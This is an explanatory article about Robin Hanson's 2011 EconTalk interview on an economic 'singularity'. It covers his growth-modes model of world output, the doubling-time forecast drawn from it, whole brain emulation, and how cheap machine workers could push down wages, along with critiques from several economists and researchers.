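# Robin Hanson on EconTalk, 2011: Growth Modes and the Technological Singularity

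## The interview and what Hanson meant by a singularity

"Hanson on the Technological Singularity" is a 2011 episode of EconTalk, a weekly economics podcast. The host, Russ Roberts, interviewed the economist Robin Hanson about a "singularity", by which Hanson meant a sudden and lasting jump in the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson argued that world output, which doubles about every 15 years, could start doubling every two weeks. He thought the most likely way to get there was to copy human brains into computers and put the copies to work. His argument draws on economic history, wage theory and neuroscience, and a listener can accept the part from one field without accepting the rest.

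### The episode and the two economists

EconTalk released the episode on 3 January 2011. At 97 minutes, it was long for the show. The next six episodes in EconTalk's feed run between 60 and 76 minutes. In *Roberts On Robots*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the episode Roberts's longest podcast in over two years and took the length as a sign of interest.

EconTalk began in 2006 and belongs to the Library of Economics and Liberty, a free-market economics website. At the time of the interview, Roberts, an economist with a doctorate from the University of Chicago, and Hanson were both at George Mason University in Virginia. Hanson was an associate professor of economics who had come to the subject late. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he took master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA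 before earning a doctorate in social science from Caltech in 1997. Economists knew him mainly for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists earlier interviews with Roberts on health, in May 2007, and on signaling, the theory that people do many things to show off their qualities, in May 2008.

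The conversation began with past changes in growth rates. The physicist Steve Hsu, in *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), a blog post published two days later, liked this introductory part but found little new in the discussion for people who had already thought about the subject. The latter part covered the copying of brains and the collapse in the value of labour, according to the blogger Eli Dourado in *The behavioral economics of strong AI*. According to EconTalk's description, the two men also discussed whether the process was feasible and the intuition behind the conclusions, and Hanson argued "for the virtues of such a world". By Hanson's account, Roberts told listeners that it might all sound crazy "but Robin makes it actually sound plausible".

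### Three meanings of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. Writers on technology borrowed the word and use it for several ideas that are easy to confuse. One listener who commented on the episode at Econlib (2011) was not sure whether Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil or a group of people had come up with the concept.

The oldest of these ideas is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then improve on that, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In the passage that Gizmodo reprints, Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the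 last invention that man need ever make". His argument is about growth in the ability of machines and does not cover output or wages.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, emphasized that people today cannot foresee what minds greater than ours will do once they exist, much as an observer outside a black hole cannot see in. Kurzweil popularized the idea and tied it to charts of accelerating technology. In *The Coming Transition in How Humanity Lives* (2024), an episode of the Preposterous Universe podcast, the physicist Sean Carroll describes the popular version, in which machines design smarter machines until growth is in effect infinite. Carroll reasonably objects that Kurzweil liked to plot the number of technological breakthroughs over time, even though it is unclear how anyone could count them objectively.

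Hanson's singularity is a change in the growth of world product, the total value of everything produced in the world in a year. EconTalk describes it as "a sudden, large increase in the rate of growth due to technological change". Hanson's blog post describes it a little more broadly, as a sudden and drastic social change that includes much faster growth. Economists try to measure world product, which partly answers an objection like Carroll's, although the estimates are very rough for the distant past.

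This definition has three consequences that set Hanson apart from the other writers. First, singularities have already happened. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an earlier article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson called the Industrial Revolution a singularity and counted the coming of agriculture as another. Second, growth does not become infinite. It moves from one steady rate to a higher one, and a quantity growing at any steady rate is still finite on any given date. Third, ordinary economic reasoning still applies after the jump. Vinge saw a wall there, but Hanson went on in the same article to discuss rents, interest rates and the legal status of robots.

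Hanson's version also does not require Good's intelligence explosion, because the forecast, according to the IEEE Spectrum article, does not depend on how fast machine intelligence improves. Machines that match people at most important mental tasks would be enough, even if they never became cleverer. Hanson could therefore doubt the most dramatic form of the explosion, in which a single machine improves itself and takes over the world. He and Yudkowsky had debated that scenario online in late 2008.

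Hanson had used the word "singularity" in its economic sense for more than a decade. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists a 1998 paper on what explosive economic growth would require. In its account, human impatience limits investment in the familiar slow state of the economy, because people will put off consumption only for a sufficient return. In a fast state, returns would be so high that only the world's total wealth would limit investment. The abstract suggests, from historical trends and without considering copied brains, that the switch might come in about a century and a half.

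The same Econlib commenter noted that Hanson emphasized growth rates and employment, while Kurzweil emphasized cheap computation, self-replicating nanotechnology and biotechnology. The commenter considered Kurzweil the more thorough of the two.

### Doubling times

Hanson expresses growth as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to become twice as large. If output doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it has multiplied by 2 to the power *t*/*T*. With a doubling time of 15 years, output multiplies each year by 2 to the power 1/15, or 1.047, which is growth of 4.7% a year. After 30 years output is four times as large, and after a century about a hundred times.

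If output doubled every two weeks, it would double 26 times in a year, growing by a factor of about 67 million. The hundredfold increase that takes a century at today's pace would take 13 weeks. The IEEE Spectrum article put world product at about $50 trillion a year. From that level, annual output would reach $100 trillion after two weeks and $1,600 trillion after ten.

Small changes in the doubling time change such totals enormously. The article gave a range of "a week to a month" for the next era. With monthly doubling, output grows 4,096-fold in a year. With weekly doubling, it grows about 4.5 quadrillion-fold, roughly a trillion times more. The two-week figure is best read as a rough indication of speed, and the 67-million-fold growth it implies should not be relied on.

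Two weeks is also shorter than Hanson's own premises support. Going from a doubling time of 15 years to one of two weeks is a speed-up of about 390 times, but the past jumps he cites in the article were speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of between about three weeks and three months. The forecast would still be of extremely fast growth, since even a three-month doubling time means sixteenfold growth in a year.

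A common misreading of Hanson's claim appears in a headline on George Mason University's press list, for a 2016 podcast on how brain emulations "Will Double Economic Growth Every Month". Hanson was describing how fast output would double. If growth itself doubled every month, the economy would speed up without end, which is closer to Kurzweil's picture. Hanson expects the growth rate to jump once, after which output keeps doubling at the new pace.

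World product can rise because people become richer or because there are more of them. Another commenter at Econlib wished Hanson had mentioned sooner that early farmers seem to have been poorer and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers before them. The human economy still grew more quickly because farming let people have children faster. Growth could again speed up while the average person became worse off if the new "people" were machines that a factory could copy.

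### Whole brain emulation

The machines Hanson had in mind were whole brain emulations, computer models of particular brains that are detailed enough to respond to inputs as those brains would. The makers of an emulation would not need to understand how thought works. If they copied the brain's parts and wiring well enough, the copy would behave like the original. Similarly, someone can repair an old radio by replacing each component with an equivalent one, without knowing why the circuit works.

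In a comment under Hsu's post, Hanson listed the three technologies required as "scans, big computers, cell models". The computers have to run a model of an entire brain at a useful speed, and cheaply enough for the result to compete with a human worker. The scan has to record the location and type of every part of every neuron in one actual brain, including the branches that receive and send signals and the synapses where neurons meet. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson asks for chemical as well as spatial detail, since shape alone may not reveal a cell's type.

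The cell models have to describe how each type of brain cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. A good model of one cell type would work for every cell of that type in anybody's brain, so everything specific to the individual, including memories and skills, has to come from the scan. Combining the scan with the models gives a program that its makers could connect to artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth. Hanson remarks that someone would then have to convince it that it was the emulation, because its last memory would be of being the human. He later shortened "emulation" to "em", the term he used with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

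Which of the three technologies arrives last could matter a good deal. In the IEEE Spectrum article Hanson expected good enough computers and scans within a few decades and thought the cell models might take longer. Hsu agreed that emulation was the most plausible near-term route to AI, because evolution had already optimised the brain, but doubted that it would come within 50 years even with enough raw computing power. Hanson replied that if the models came last, "that would imply a more disruptive transition". He didn't say why, but presumably computers would by then be cheap and plentiful, so the first working emulation could be copied millions of times almost at once. If computing power came last, the first emulations would be expensive, and the economy would have some years to adjust while their cost fell.

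### The argument as a chain

Hanson argues that economic growth has jumped before, once with farming and once with industry, and could jump again. He concedes in the IEEE Spectrum article, though, that it would be foolish to count on every past pattern continuing. He thinks cheap artificial workers could cause the next jump. Owners of land, machines and businesses would then collect most of the income, while human labour would earn little of it.

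For the third link, Hanson has to explain why artificial workers, rather than some other invention, would have this effect. He argues that improving one small sector cannot do much for the whole economy. Radical nanotechnology, for example, would cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which by his figures made up less than 10% of the American economy. Labour goes into everything, and wages account directly for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap replacement for workers would affect nearly all production.

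Some parts of this argument could be true even if others are false. The historical pattern could hold even if some other invention brought the next jump. Artificial workers could push wages down even if growth rose only to 10% a year. The economic reasoning requires machines that can do most human mental work, however they are made. Hanson guessed that they would arrive through emulation. The AI systems that do skilled mental work in 2026 learned from data and are not copies of anyone's brain, so they are evidence against that guess but not against the economic reasoning.

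Roberts accepted less of this than his remark about plausibility suggests. Hanson reported that Roberts had two main doubts. One, about the third link, was whether a brain is nothing more than its physical parts. The other, about the fourth, was whether cheap robots would lower wages. Hanson thought the second would be easier to settle because it was a plain application of standard economic theory, and he asked other economists to weigh in. By 5 January he had added links to replies from Karl Smith, Nick Rowe and Hsu.

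## Growth modes: the historical data and the forecast drawn from them

Hanson claimed that growth has jumped before and could jump again by a similar factor, and neither of the main doubts he reported from Roberts concerned this claim. He had worked it out a decade before the interview in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, written in 1998 and revised in 2000. The paper divides the past two million years into a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate, and calculates what another jump like the earlier ones would bring.

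### Estimates of output over two million years

Nobody recorded world product before the last century or two, so Hanson used estimates, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had derived output from guesses about population. This is possible because most people before about 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so output was roughly population times a small, fixed income. For 10,000 BC, for example, David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, multiplies 4 million people by $400 each to get a world product of $1.6 billion.

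De Long's figures for earlier dates came from forty-year-old speculation. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. He ended up with 54 data points, each expressed as the number of people the world's output could have supported at subsistence level.

The growth rate for the hunting era therefore rests on very few numbers. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million takes fewer than nine doublings, which over two million years averages one every 230,000 years, whatever the population did in between. The anthropologists whose work Hanson used had found only that they could not reject steady growth over that time, which is weaker than finding that growth was steady.

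### How one mode replaces another

Hanson first added several exponential curves together, so that the faster ones start out tiny and eventually dominate. He needed four, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He could find no era to match the 58-year curve, which seemed to be there only to make the change to industry gradual enough. He preferred a second formula, a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination, in which the abruptness of each change can vary:

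C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's contribution, y is the new mode's, and the power a sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. The best fit with three modes gave the figures below. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 |
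| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

When a is 1, the formula adds x and y. When a is very large, the result is the larger of x and y, so growth switches instantly to the faster mode. For values of a in between, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a).

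For the change to farming, the best fit was a = 2.4. Farming's weight was 0.4% when it was a tenth the size of hunting and 99.6% when it was ten times the size. For the change to industry, the best fit was a = 0.094, which gives weights of 45% and 55% at the same relative sizes. Industry therefore affects growth while it is still a tiny part of the economy, but takes a very long time to take over completely. On these figures, farming's weight rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of its own doubling times. The same rise takes industry about 430 years, nearly 70 of its own doubling times. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

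The slow change also explains why output doubles about every 15 years even though the fitted industrial rate is a doubling every 6.3 years. The economy is still in the middle of the transition, so its growth rate is a weighted average of farming's and industry's. Farming's growth is close to zero, and industry's 6.3-year doubling time means growth of about 11% a year. If industry's weight is a little over 40%, the average is somewhat under 5% a year, which doubles output about every 15 years.

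In the mailing-list thread *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), Hal Finney, a computer scientist who had read an early draft of Hanson's paper, asked whether farming still produced more than industry, as a crossover date of about 2020 seemed to imply. He thought a doubling time of 15 or 58 years more reasonable than 6.3. In the May version, Hanson accepted that the labels "farming" and "industry" could not be literal, because much of the non-farm economy would have to count as "old". He suggested that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. As evidence, which he called weak, he noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. This does not settle what the 6.3-year figure measures.

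### The forecast

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would come from the same distribution as the past ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The forecast's precision depends on the choice of curve. Under the plain sum of four exponentials, the same method gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Hanson first announced the idea on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), with a similarly wide forecast of one month to four years.

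The forecast also depends on starting from the fitted growth rate instead of the observed one. Speed-ups of 60 to 250 times would cut the observed doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months. The same speed-ups would cut the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 5.5 weeks, which is close to the faster range in the IEEE Spectrum article, "a week to a month". Anyone who doubts that industrial growth is heading for 11% a year therefore has reason to prefer the slower forecast.

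To estimate when the next mode would arrive, Hanson supposed that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, so each mode might last for a similar number of doublings. If industry raised world product by as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. He also counted a mode's own doublings from the time it begins to dominate. Industry begins to dominate only in 2020, and between seven and a half and nine doublings of 6.3 years each would then put the next mode in 2067 or 2075. With brain growth as the model, the two methods give 2072 and 2120. The IEEE Spectrum article includes both an "overdue" transition and one by around 2075, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

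Hanson later revised the wording of the forecast. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, to a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the later version it "could see" such a change, and the doubling time was "roughly two weeks or less". In his later abstract he also wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time "measured in days, not years". The model was still a sum of four exponentials or a CES combination of three.

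The change itself would take only a few years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Finney (2004) reposted to another mailing list, Hanson imagined a transition as gradual as the industrial one. In his scenario, world growth rises from 6% in 2040 to 8% in 2042, then to 14%, 50%, 150% and, in 2046, 500%. Finney objected that Hanson had argued elsewhere that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer. The essay contains a partial answer. Computers had left growth limited by the slow increase in the human workforce, and machine workers would remove that limit.

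### How well the model predicts

Hanson's CES curve follows the 54 data points with an average error of 1.7%. The best hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster until it becomes infinite, has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. But the CES curve has eight adjustable numbers (three doubling times, three starting levels and two powers), which make a close fit easier. The data are also uncertain by far more than 1.7%, so that figure measures only how closely the curve follows De Long's series, which may be quite inaccurate.

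In a better test, Hanson used only figures up to 1900 to predict how much world product would grow by 2000. The sum of four exponentials predicted growth by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. Awkwardly, the CES model, which Hanson preferred, did worse. It predicted a factor of 22 because it put the crossover to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates.

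Hanson's preferred figures imply that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, as industry's weight kept rising, but it only doubled according to Roodman's figures for Open Philanthropy. The comparison is rough because Roodman and De Long measured output differently. Still, growth has not sped up as the model predicts, which counts against the 6.3-year doubling time.

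None of these tests involves predicting a jump, but Hanson's figures allow a crude attempt. Suppose someone in 1700 knew only about the jump from hunting to farming, which sped up growth roughly 250 times. Using Hanson's method, they would have predicted that the next mode would have a doubling time of 3.7 years and would arrive in about AD 3200, once farming had doubled as many times as hunting had. They would have been right to expect an enormous acceleration, but they would have dated it more than a thousand years too late and predicted growth four times as fast as the world has actually seen.

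### The size of the sample and the quality of the data

Hanson has data on only two economic jumps, to farming and to industry. If the number of times the doubling time halves at each jump follows a normal distribution, a standard 95% prediction interval from those two jumps puts the next mode's doubling time between about an hour and a half and about seven years. Adding the jump from brain growth to hunting narrows the interval to between three and a half days and seven weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from treating the evolution of brains as an earlier stage of the same process as economic growth, but Hanson remarked that brain size is not obviously comparable with world product.

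Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern. But in *A note on historical economic growth*, he finds Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess about what happens if they do follow one.

The data behind the jumps are weak as well. Garfinkel's review of the evidence on growth before modern times, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced the standard population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson's population estimates for the same millennia came from De Long, who took them from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky", then added, "Well, not often." What We Owe the Future's review of six population datasets,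 *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), describes the approach in all of them as "educated guess-work".

Hanson concedes much of this. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" and looked to archaeology instead. His model implies that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but they would be equally unsurprising if growth had been accelerating gradually all along.

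### Jumps or continuous acceleration

The main rival to Hanson's account is that growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that this happens because more people have more ideas, which raise output and allow still more people. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts finds this pattern in De Long's figures, with growth rates rising roughly in line with the size of the economy.

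*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) is the most careful statistical treatment of the idea. It models the growth rate of world product, y, as roughly s × y^B, with random shocks added. When B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Each doubling then takes roughly two-thirds as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the model's median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047.

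Roodman does not take infinite output literally, and earlier forecasts of this kind have failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected population along a similar curve, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. One explanation, from Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, is that from about 1880 people responded to higher output by having fewer children, which broke the loop between output, people and ideas. Growth has been roughly constant since about 1900.

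The history fits neither account neatly. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated what might come next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. A burst in the nineteenth century followed by steadier growth looks more like a jump to a new mode. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, argued that three exponentials fit the figures after 1500 terribly, and that these figures are the most reliable. He added that a model with more adjustable numbers should fit better in any case.

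In a comment under Garfinkel's post, Roodman made the related criticism that Hanson's paper never specified how the errors should behave. Without that, any curve can be said to fit, because whatever it misses can be counted as error. If the curve is right, the errors should be independent of one another, but Hanson had noticed that his came in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Roodman also knew of no simple theory that would produce growth in jumps, but still found it quite plausible that growth had happened that way. He gave significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

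Garfinkel's position is the most damaging to the forecast, even though it lends some support to the idea of jumps. Garfinkel found very little support for continuous acceleration and thought that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fitted the evidence at least as well. In a regression on population figures up to 1700, the estimate of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so steady exponential growth was within the margin of error. But Garfinkel also thought that the eras differ in kind. Human evolution may have driven most growth among foragers, while farming societies grew by clearing land and spreading better crops, and industry brought fossil fuels and organised research. If so, there is little reason to treat the speed-ups as draws from one distribution, as Hanson's calculation requires.

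Karnofsky asked how much would be lost if continuous acceleration turned out to be wrong and growth modes right, and the answer was not very much. Hanson's account also leads to explosive growth, most likely this century, though the approach to physical limits could take until the next century. Roodman noted that it leads to a mathematical singularity if the jumps continue, since each mode would be far shorter than the last. Hanson did not predict such a singularity, because he expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

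Either account also weakens the assumption that growth must stay as it has been for the past century, which was enough for Karnofsky's purposes. The theoretical case that automation would speed up growth can be made without ancient population figures, although Karnofsky accepted that it would be somewhat weaker. Hanson's forecast of a two-week doubling time depends on the historical data, because it assumes that the next jump will be similar in size to the earlier ones.

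## Copied brains: feasibility, faster growth and falling wages

Hanson suggested that emulations, or copied brains, could set off the next jump in growth. Roberts's two main doubts were whether a copied brain would work as the original did and whether cheap copies would lower wages.

### Whether a copied brain would work

Hanson argued from physics that a good enough model of a brain's parts and their connections must behave as the brain does. Brains consist of cells that send signals to each other, and those cells are made of the same parts as everything else. Scientists know well how those parts interact locally, although they usually can't calculate the combined result. Roberts replied that this assumes "all there is to our brain is its physicality", which not everyone accepts. As a religious person, he could imagine something that nobody can observe. Hanson treated this as a question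 of hard science, on which he thought economists should defer to people who know the field.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought Hanson was defending more than his argument needed. The argument requires only that a machine give roughly the right outputs for its inputs, whatever the truth about the mind. An emulation with no inner experience would still compete for jobs if it worked as well as the person it was copied from. The unobservable something Roberts had in mind matters to the economics only if it changes what people do.

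However, physics does not settle how much detail is "good enough". If a cell's behaviour depends on chemistry that the scan misses, the copy will fail, and researchers may not find out until they run it. Writing in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson found two early projects encouraging. Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, had modelled about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses from a rat's cortex by 2006. A Stockholm team had simulated 8 million much simpler neurons. Brain mapping has since advanced, and in 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. But a human brain has some 86 billion, a wiring map does not show how each cell responds to its inputs, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

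Hsu thought building a mind from scratch would be even harder. In *The Singularity and economic history*, Hsu wrote that most estimates of the computing power AI needs cover running a brain but leave out the computation that went into evolving it.

Developers got around that problem by training AI on text and other data that people had produced, which let them draw on what human brains can do without scanning one. The resulting systems became broadly capable well ahead of emulation. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed every human on a two-hour coding exam set by its developer, Anthropic.

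### Three reasons for faster growth

Hanson himself raised the obvious objection that machines have been replacing and helping workers for centuries without setting off explosive growth. He gave three reasons why machines that could do most mental work would be different.

The first is that workers could be made faster. A human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, while a factory could produce machine workers as fast as employers wanted them. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth copy a few thousand or less. Training would also get cheaper, since a firm could train a few machines intensively and copy the best. Hanson thought that being able to make and retire workers at will could "easily double or quadruple growth rates".

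The price of computing has also long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so once most workers are computers, the cost of a worker falls at that rate. Finally, Hanson says most improvements to a thing come from the people who build and use it, so an economy full of computers would improve computers faster than ever.

Of these factors, Hanson put a number only on the speed of making workers. Quadrupling today's growth rate would cut the doubling time from 15 years to a little under four. Cheaper computing and faster innovation would have to speed growth up about another hundredfold to cut it to two weeks, and the article includes no calculation showing that they would.

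### Tasks as land, machines as a rising sea

To explain wages, Hanson pictures every task in the economy as a point on a landscape, where height is the advantage people have over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. Machines do the tasks under water, and people and machines do equally well at those along the shore. The water rises as machines improve or get cheaper.

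As machines take over more tasks, they affect pay in two ways. They substitute for the workers who did those tasks, which lowers those workers' pay. They also complement everyone else, because most tasks are worth more when people or machines do the others well. Mass-produced cars raised the pay of machinists and car designers in the 1920s and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands. So far the gains have outweighed the losses.

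Hanson expected this to change if the water reached a wide plateau, meaning a large number of tasks at which people have about the same advantage. A small further rise would then flood most of the economy at once. Emulations would produce such a plateau, since a copy of a human brain should be about as good as a human at nearly everything. The abilities of AI trained on data are much less even. It may be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so Hanson's argument for a sudden flood does not automatically apply to it.

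Humans might keep some jobs even then. Rich people may want human servants and entertainers, and pay for that work could rise. If machines could do every job, wages would drop too low for most people to live on.

### The growth model

Hanson had worked out the same ideas in mathematical form in the late 1990s. The simplest model that Hanson sets out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* has this equation for output:

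Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, for example, 10% more labour raises output by about 2.4%. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and machine workers, U, so a machine worker is a perfect substitute for a human one. Ordinary computers are complements to labour, because adding more makes each worker more productive.

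While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers and U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person, and rises with it. As computers get cheaper, a machine worker eventually becomes as good an investment as an ordinary computer. From then on, investors add machine workers until the wage only just covers the cost of the hardware. With steady interest rates, wages fall as fast as computer prices, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years. At that rate, a wage of $30 an hour would fall below $1 within a decade.

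The steady growth rate of output in the model is

g = (a + hn + mc) / (1 − β − m)

where a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), n is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%). The weights h and m show how much of production depends on human labour and on computers. Before machine workers arrive, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02, and with β at 0.5 the formula gives growth of 4.3% a year. Afterwards labour's whole weight moves to computers, so h is zero and m is 0.27. The input that improves fastest now counts for far more, and growth rises to 45%. Hanson's variations on these numbers show how much depends on them.

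| Case | Doubling time of output | Human wages |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years | Rise |
| Machines do most work, but some jobs stay human (h = 0.05) | 27 months | Rise |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months | Halve every two years |
| Machines can do every job, and all inputs count for 20% more | Under 6 months | Halve every two years |

Keeping a fifth of labour's weight for people makes wages rise instead of fall, but slows growth only modestly. The prediction of fast growth is therefore more robust than the prediction of falling wages.

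None of these cases comes near a doubling time of two weeks. Hanson called his estimates conservative because they assume that technology doesn't improve faster when the economy grows faster. In another version, technology improves with production experience, but the results are too sensitive to small changes to support a two-week figure. Moving 3.6% of labour's weight to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 4% makes growth accelerate without limit.

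A more realistic version lets machines take over jobs one type at a time. Suppose people's advantage over machines is three times as large at the job three-quarters of the way up the scale as at the job one-quarter of the way up. If output per person were growing by 22% a year, machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. With a hundredfold difference, the same equations give about ten years.

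Hanson's model also fits the history that sceptics cite against it, because it predicts rising wages for as long as machines do few of the jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Giant fire-breathing robots with rocket boots and laser eyes* (2006) objected that people have predicted falling wages ever since the Industrial Revolution, while real wages have risen over every thirty-year span. That record cannot show whether Hanson is right, nor does it guarantee that wages will keep rising. In a comment at Econlib in October 2011, Hanson wrote that he expected a big, sudden effect within a century but that it was not close.

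### The dispute with Roberts over wages

On the podcast, Hanson argued from supply and demand that when producers can supply almost any quantity of something at a given cost, and that cost drops, the price usually drops too. He thought Roberts would accept this for computer memory, but Roberts would not accept it for wages because he did not believe that an abundance of cheap immigrant labor lowers them.

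Hanson then gave a more extreme example, in which trillions of immigrants were waiting just offshore, all willing to work for a dollar an hour. If a country let in as many as wanted to come, he said, wages would fall to a dollar an hour. Roberts answered, "You can't just say your wage will be driven down", because workers whose skills complement the newcomers' would earn more. He also pointed to complicated secondary effects. Hanson granted this but thought wages would still probably fall.

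Roberts's reply works well for real immigrants, because they are limited in number and differ from local workers in language and skills, which leaves plenty of complementary work. It works less well for Hanson's trillions of robots, which could fill the complementary jobs too. Who is right about robots therefore depends on whether much work remains that robots cannot do, and the outcome in Hanson's model depends on the same condition.

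Evidence from factories suggests that robots compete with workers more directly than immigrants do. *From Immigrants to Robots* (Borjas and Freeman, 2019) estimated that one additional robot reduces employment and pay in an industry about as much as two or three additional workers would, and far more than one additional immigrant would. But the study measured effects within the industry that installed the robots, and many of the gains Roberts had in mind would occur elsewhere.

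Another reader of Overcoming Bias asked Hanson what each worker would have less of if copied brains joined the workforce. The reader argued that extra workers lower pay only if something they work with doesn't grow as fast as their numbers. A second Earth, with its own people and land, would not make this one poorer.

The Canadian economist Nick Rowe's answer was land. *Robots Raise a Row(e) in Economics Land* (2012) reprints part of a post in which Rowe tries to construct the worst case for workers. Robots are the only capital, each can do anything a human can, including making more robots, and they get easier to make every year. His equation is

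C + I/a = L + K

where C is the consumer goods produced in a year, I is new robots, L is human workers, K is existing robots, and a rises as robots get easier to make. Wages do not fall in this economy. A worker can always produce one unit of consumer goods a year, however many robots there are, and so can always earn one unit. Robot owners get richer, but not at the worker's expense.

Rowe added that everything changes once production needs land or other forms of capital. Suppose that land accounts for 10% of production, in an equation like Hanson's, and that robots multiply the workforce by a thousand. Output and the rent on each acre both rise about 500-fold, while the wage halves. An hour's pay then rents a thousandth as much land as before, so workers who could otherwise live on half their old wage may be unable to afford housing.

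Eli Dourado accepted Hanson's economics but doubted that employers would want emulations. He argued that dealing with a human travel agent is less efficient than using a booking website, because people have to make small talk and show that they care. Emulations would resent constant monitoring, as office workers do, and their owners might feel guilty about paying a trillion human-like beings just enough to survive. Dourado therefore expected customers to prefer specialised software with no feelings. He still expected labour to lose much of its value, but thought average income would rise substantially, even counting any machines that deserve moral consideration. The AI of 2026 is much more general than the tools he described, but he was right that businesses would not wait for emulations.

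### Owners, and people who own nothing

Hanson expected that even as wages fell, the wealth of people who owned land, or businesses that build or run machines, would grow about as fast as the economy. In his 18-month case, someone with a fixed share of the world's capital would become about 90 times richer in ten years, while the $30 wage fell to less than a dollar.

The economist Bryan Caplan discussed this with Hanson in May 2011 and reported at Econlib (2011) that they nearly agreed. Pay for both humans and robots would fall to the subsistence wage, just enough to keep a worker in existence. Humans would still live well because they'd own land, capital and robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, who expected growing abundance, and Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to keep living standards low.

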